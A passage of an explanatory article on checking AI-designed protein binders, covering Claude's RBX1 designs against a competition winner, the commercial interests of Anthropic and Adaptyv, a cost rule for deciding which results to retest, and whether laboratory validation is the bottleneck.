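The best comparison with earlier work concerns RBX1, a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. Anthropic had the winning entry from a public competition remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs, a side-by-side test that the Ginkgo study lacked. The measure is the dissociation constant, the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so lower values mean tighter binding. Claude's top design had a value of 3.9 nanomolar, and the competition winner had 45. The winner had measured 26 in the original competition, so values from different plates can differ by a factor of nearly two, but the two designs differed by a factor of more than eleven.

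These tests measured only binding. Nobody determined the structure of any of the designs or tested whether they change what their targets do. Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates and affinities.

#### Commercial ties

Anthropic chose the targets, placed the orders and decided the final labels. After both companies had reported their results, it wrote the rule for combining them, and it lists Claude Science, its own research application, as an author of the technical report. The rule seems to have had little effect on the headline count, since Adaptyv alone classified 336 designs as binders, compared with 354 in the final count. Anthropic also released the data behind each label, so others can apply a different rule.

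Adaptyv has its own interest in a good result because it sells laboratory tests to human designers and AI agents, and its post about the study invites readers to connect their agents to its service. The post says Claude surpassed the hit rates in all of Adaptyv's earlier competitions. Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and reports no significant difference for two of the six targets. For one of these two, Adaptyv highlights a success rate more than three times higher, based on one binder in 30 designs compared with one in 106.

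None of this suggests that either company altered a measurement. The blinding would have made it hard for them to favour one Claude model over the other, but it would not have prevented a bias in favour of all the designs, because both companies knew whose order it was. Mixing in coded sequences from other designers, including some known not to bind, would protect against that bias as well.

### Who pays, and which results to repeat

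The developer usually pays for confirmation, as Anthropic did, and so decides how much is done. Public money can support work that no single company has much reason to fund. The US Department of Energy, for example, helped pay for the catalyst comparison. A competitor might pay to check a result it wants to build on, but has little reason to publish a successful repeat.

Confirmation can cost much less than the computing that precedes it. Anthropic gave each single-target campaign a computing budget of $10,000 for 30 designs, or about $333 per design. The aptamer screen cost about $3 per candidate, including DNA and reagents but apparently not staff time.

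A laboratory that can't repeat everything should consider what a false result would cost:

expected saving = chance the result is false × chance the repeat catches it × cost of acting on it − cost of the repeat

Suppose a candidate has passed two tests and has a 23% chance of being false, and the next step is a $50,000 animal study. A third test that costs $1,000 and catches 95% of false results saves about $9,900 on average, after subtracting its cost. The same test isn't worth $1,000 if the result only decides what goes into a few wells on the next plate. Results that affect many later rounds of a search are worth repeating more times than their own value suggests.

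Retesting only the important positives can't show how many good candidates the first test missed. Polaris' *Benchmarking RFdiffusion generated binders for IL-7Ra* describes an experiment that also retested some negatives. An earlier study had tested 95 computer-designed proteins and found 32 binders. Adaptyv retested all 32, plus ten chosen at random from the 63 non-binders. If one of those ten had bound, that would have suggested the first test missed about six binders among the 63, although ten is a small sample.

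The agent that made the claim should not choose which experiments to repeat. The laboratory can pick some at random after the agent has filed its results, and add the most consequential ones.

### Whether validation is now the bottleneck

Cutts and colleagues call physical validation the "primary bottleneck" in biological discovery, because AI systems can now propose candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. They estimate that one round of protein testing takes three to six weeks. Claude's design campaigns took one or two days, but Anthropic writes that laboratory validation still takes weeks. Scientific American similarly notes that people had to verify and interpret A-Lab's contested results after the machines had finished.

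Better predictions would help, but they are not yet accurate enough to replace the measurements. In the myoglobin work, the structure-prediction model Boltz-2 was no better than chance at identifying binders. None of the 25 designs it rated most confidently was a hit, whereas 25 random picks from the same library would have included about five. None of Claude's designs against maltose-binding protein bound, yet their computed scores were almost as high as those of designs for targets with many binders.

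In this kind of work, the bottleneck is confirming hits, and a faster screen would make it worse by producing more hits to confirm. The aptamer screen measured about 1,000 sequences at once in rounds of about ten days, but the team tested eight of the project's roughly 4,400 sequences individually by the second method.
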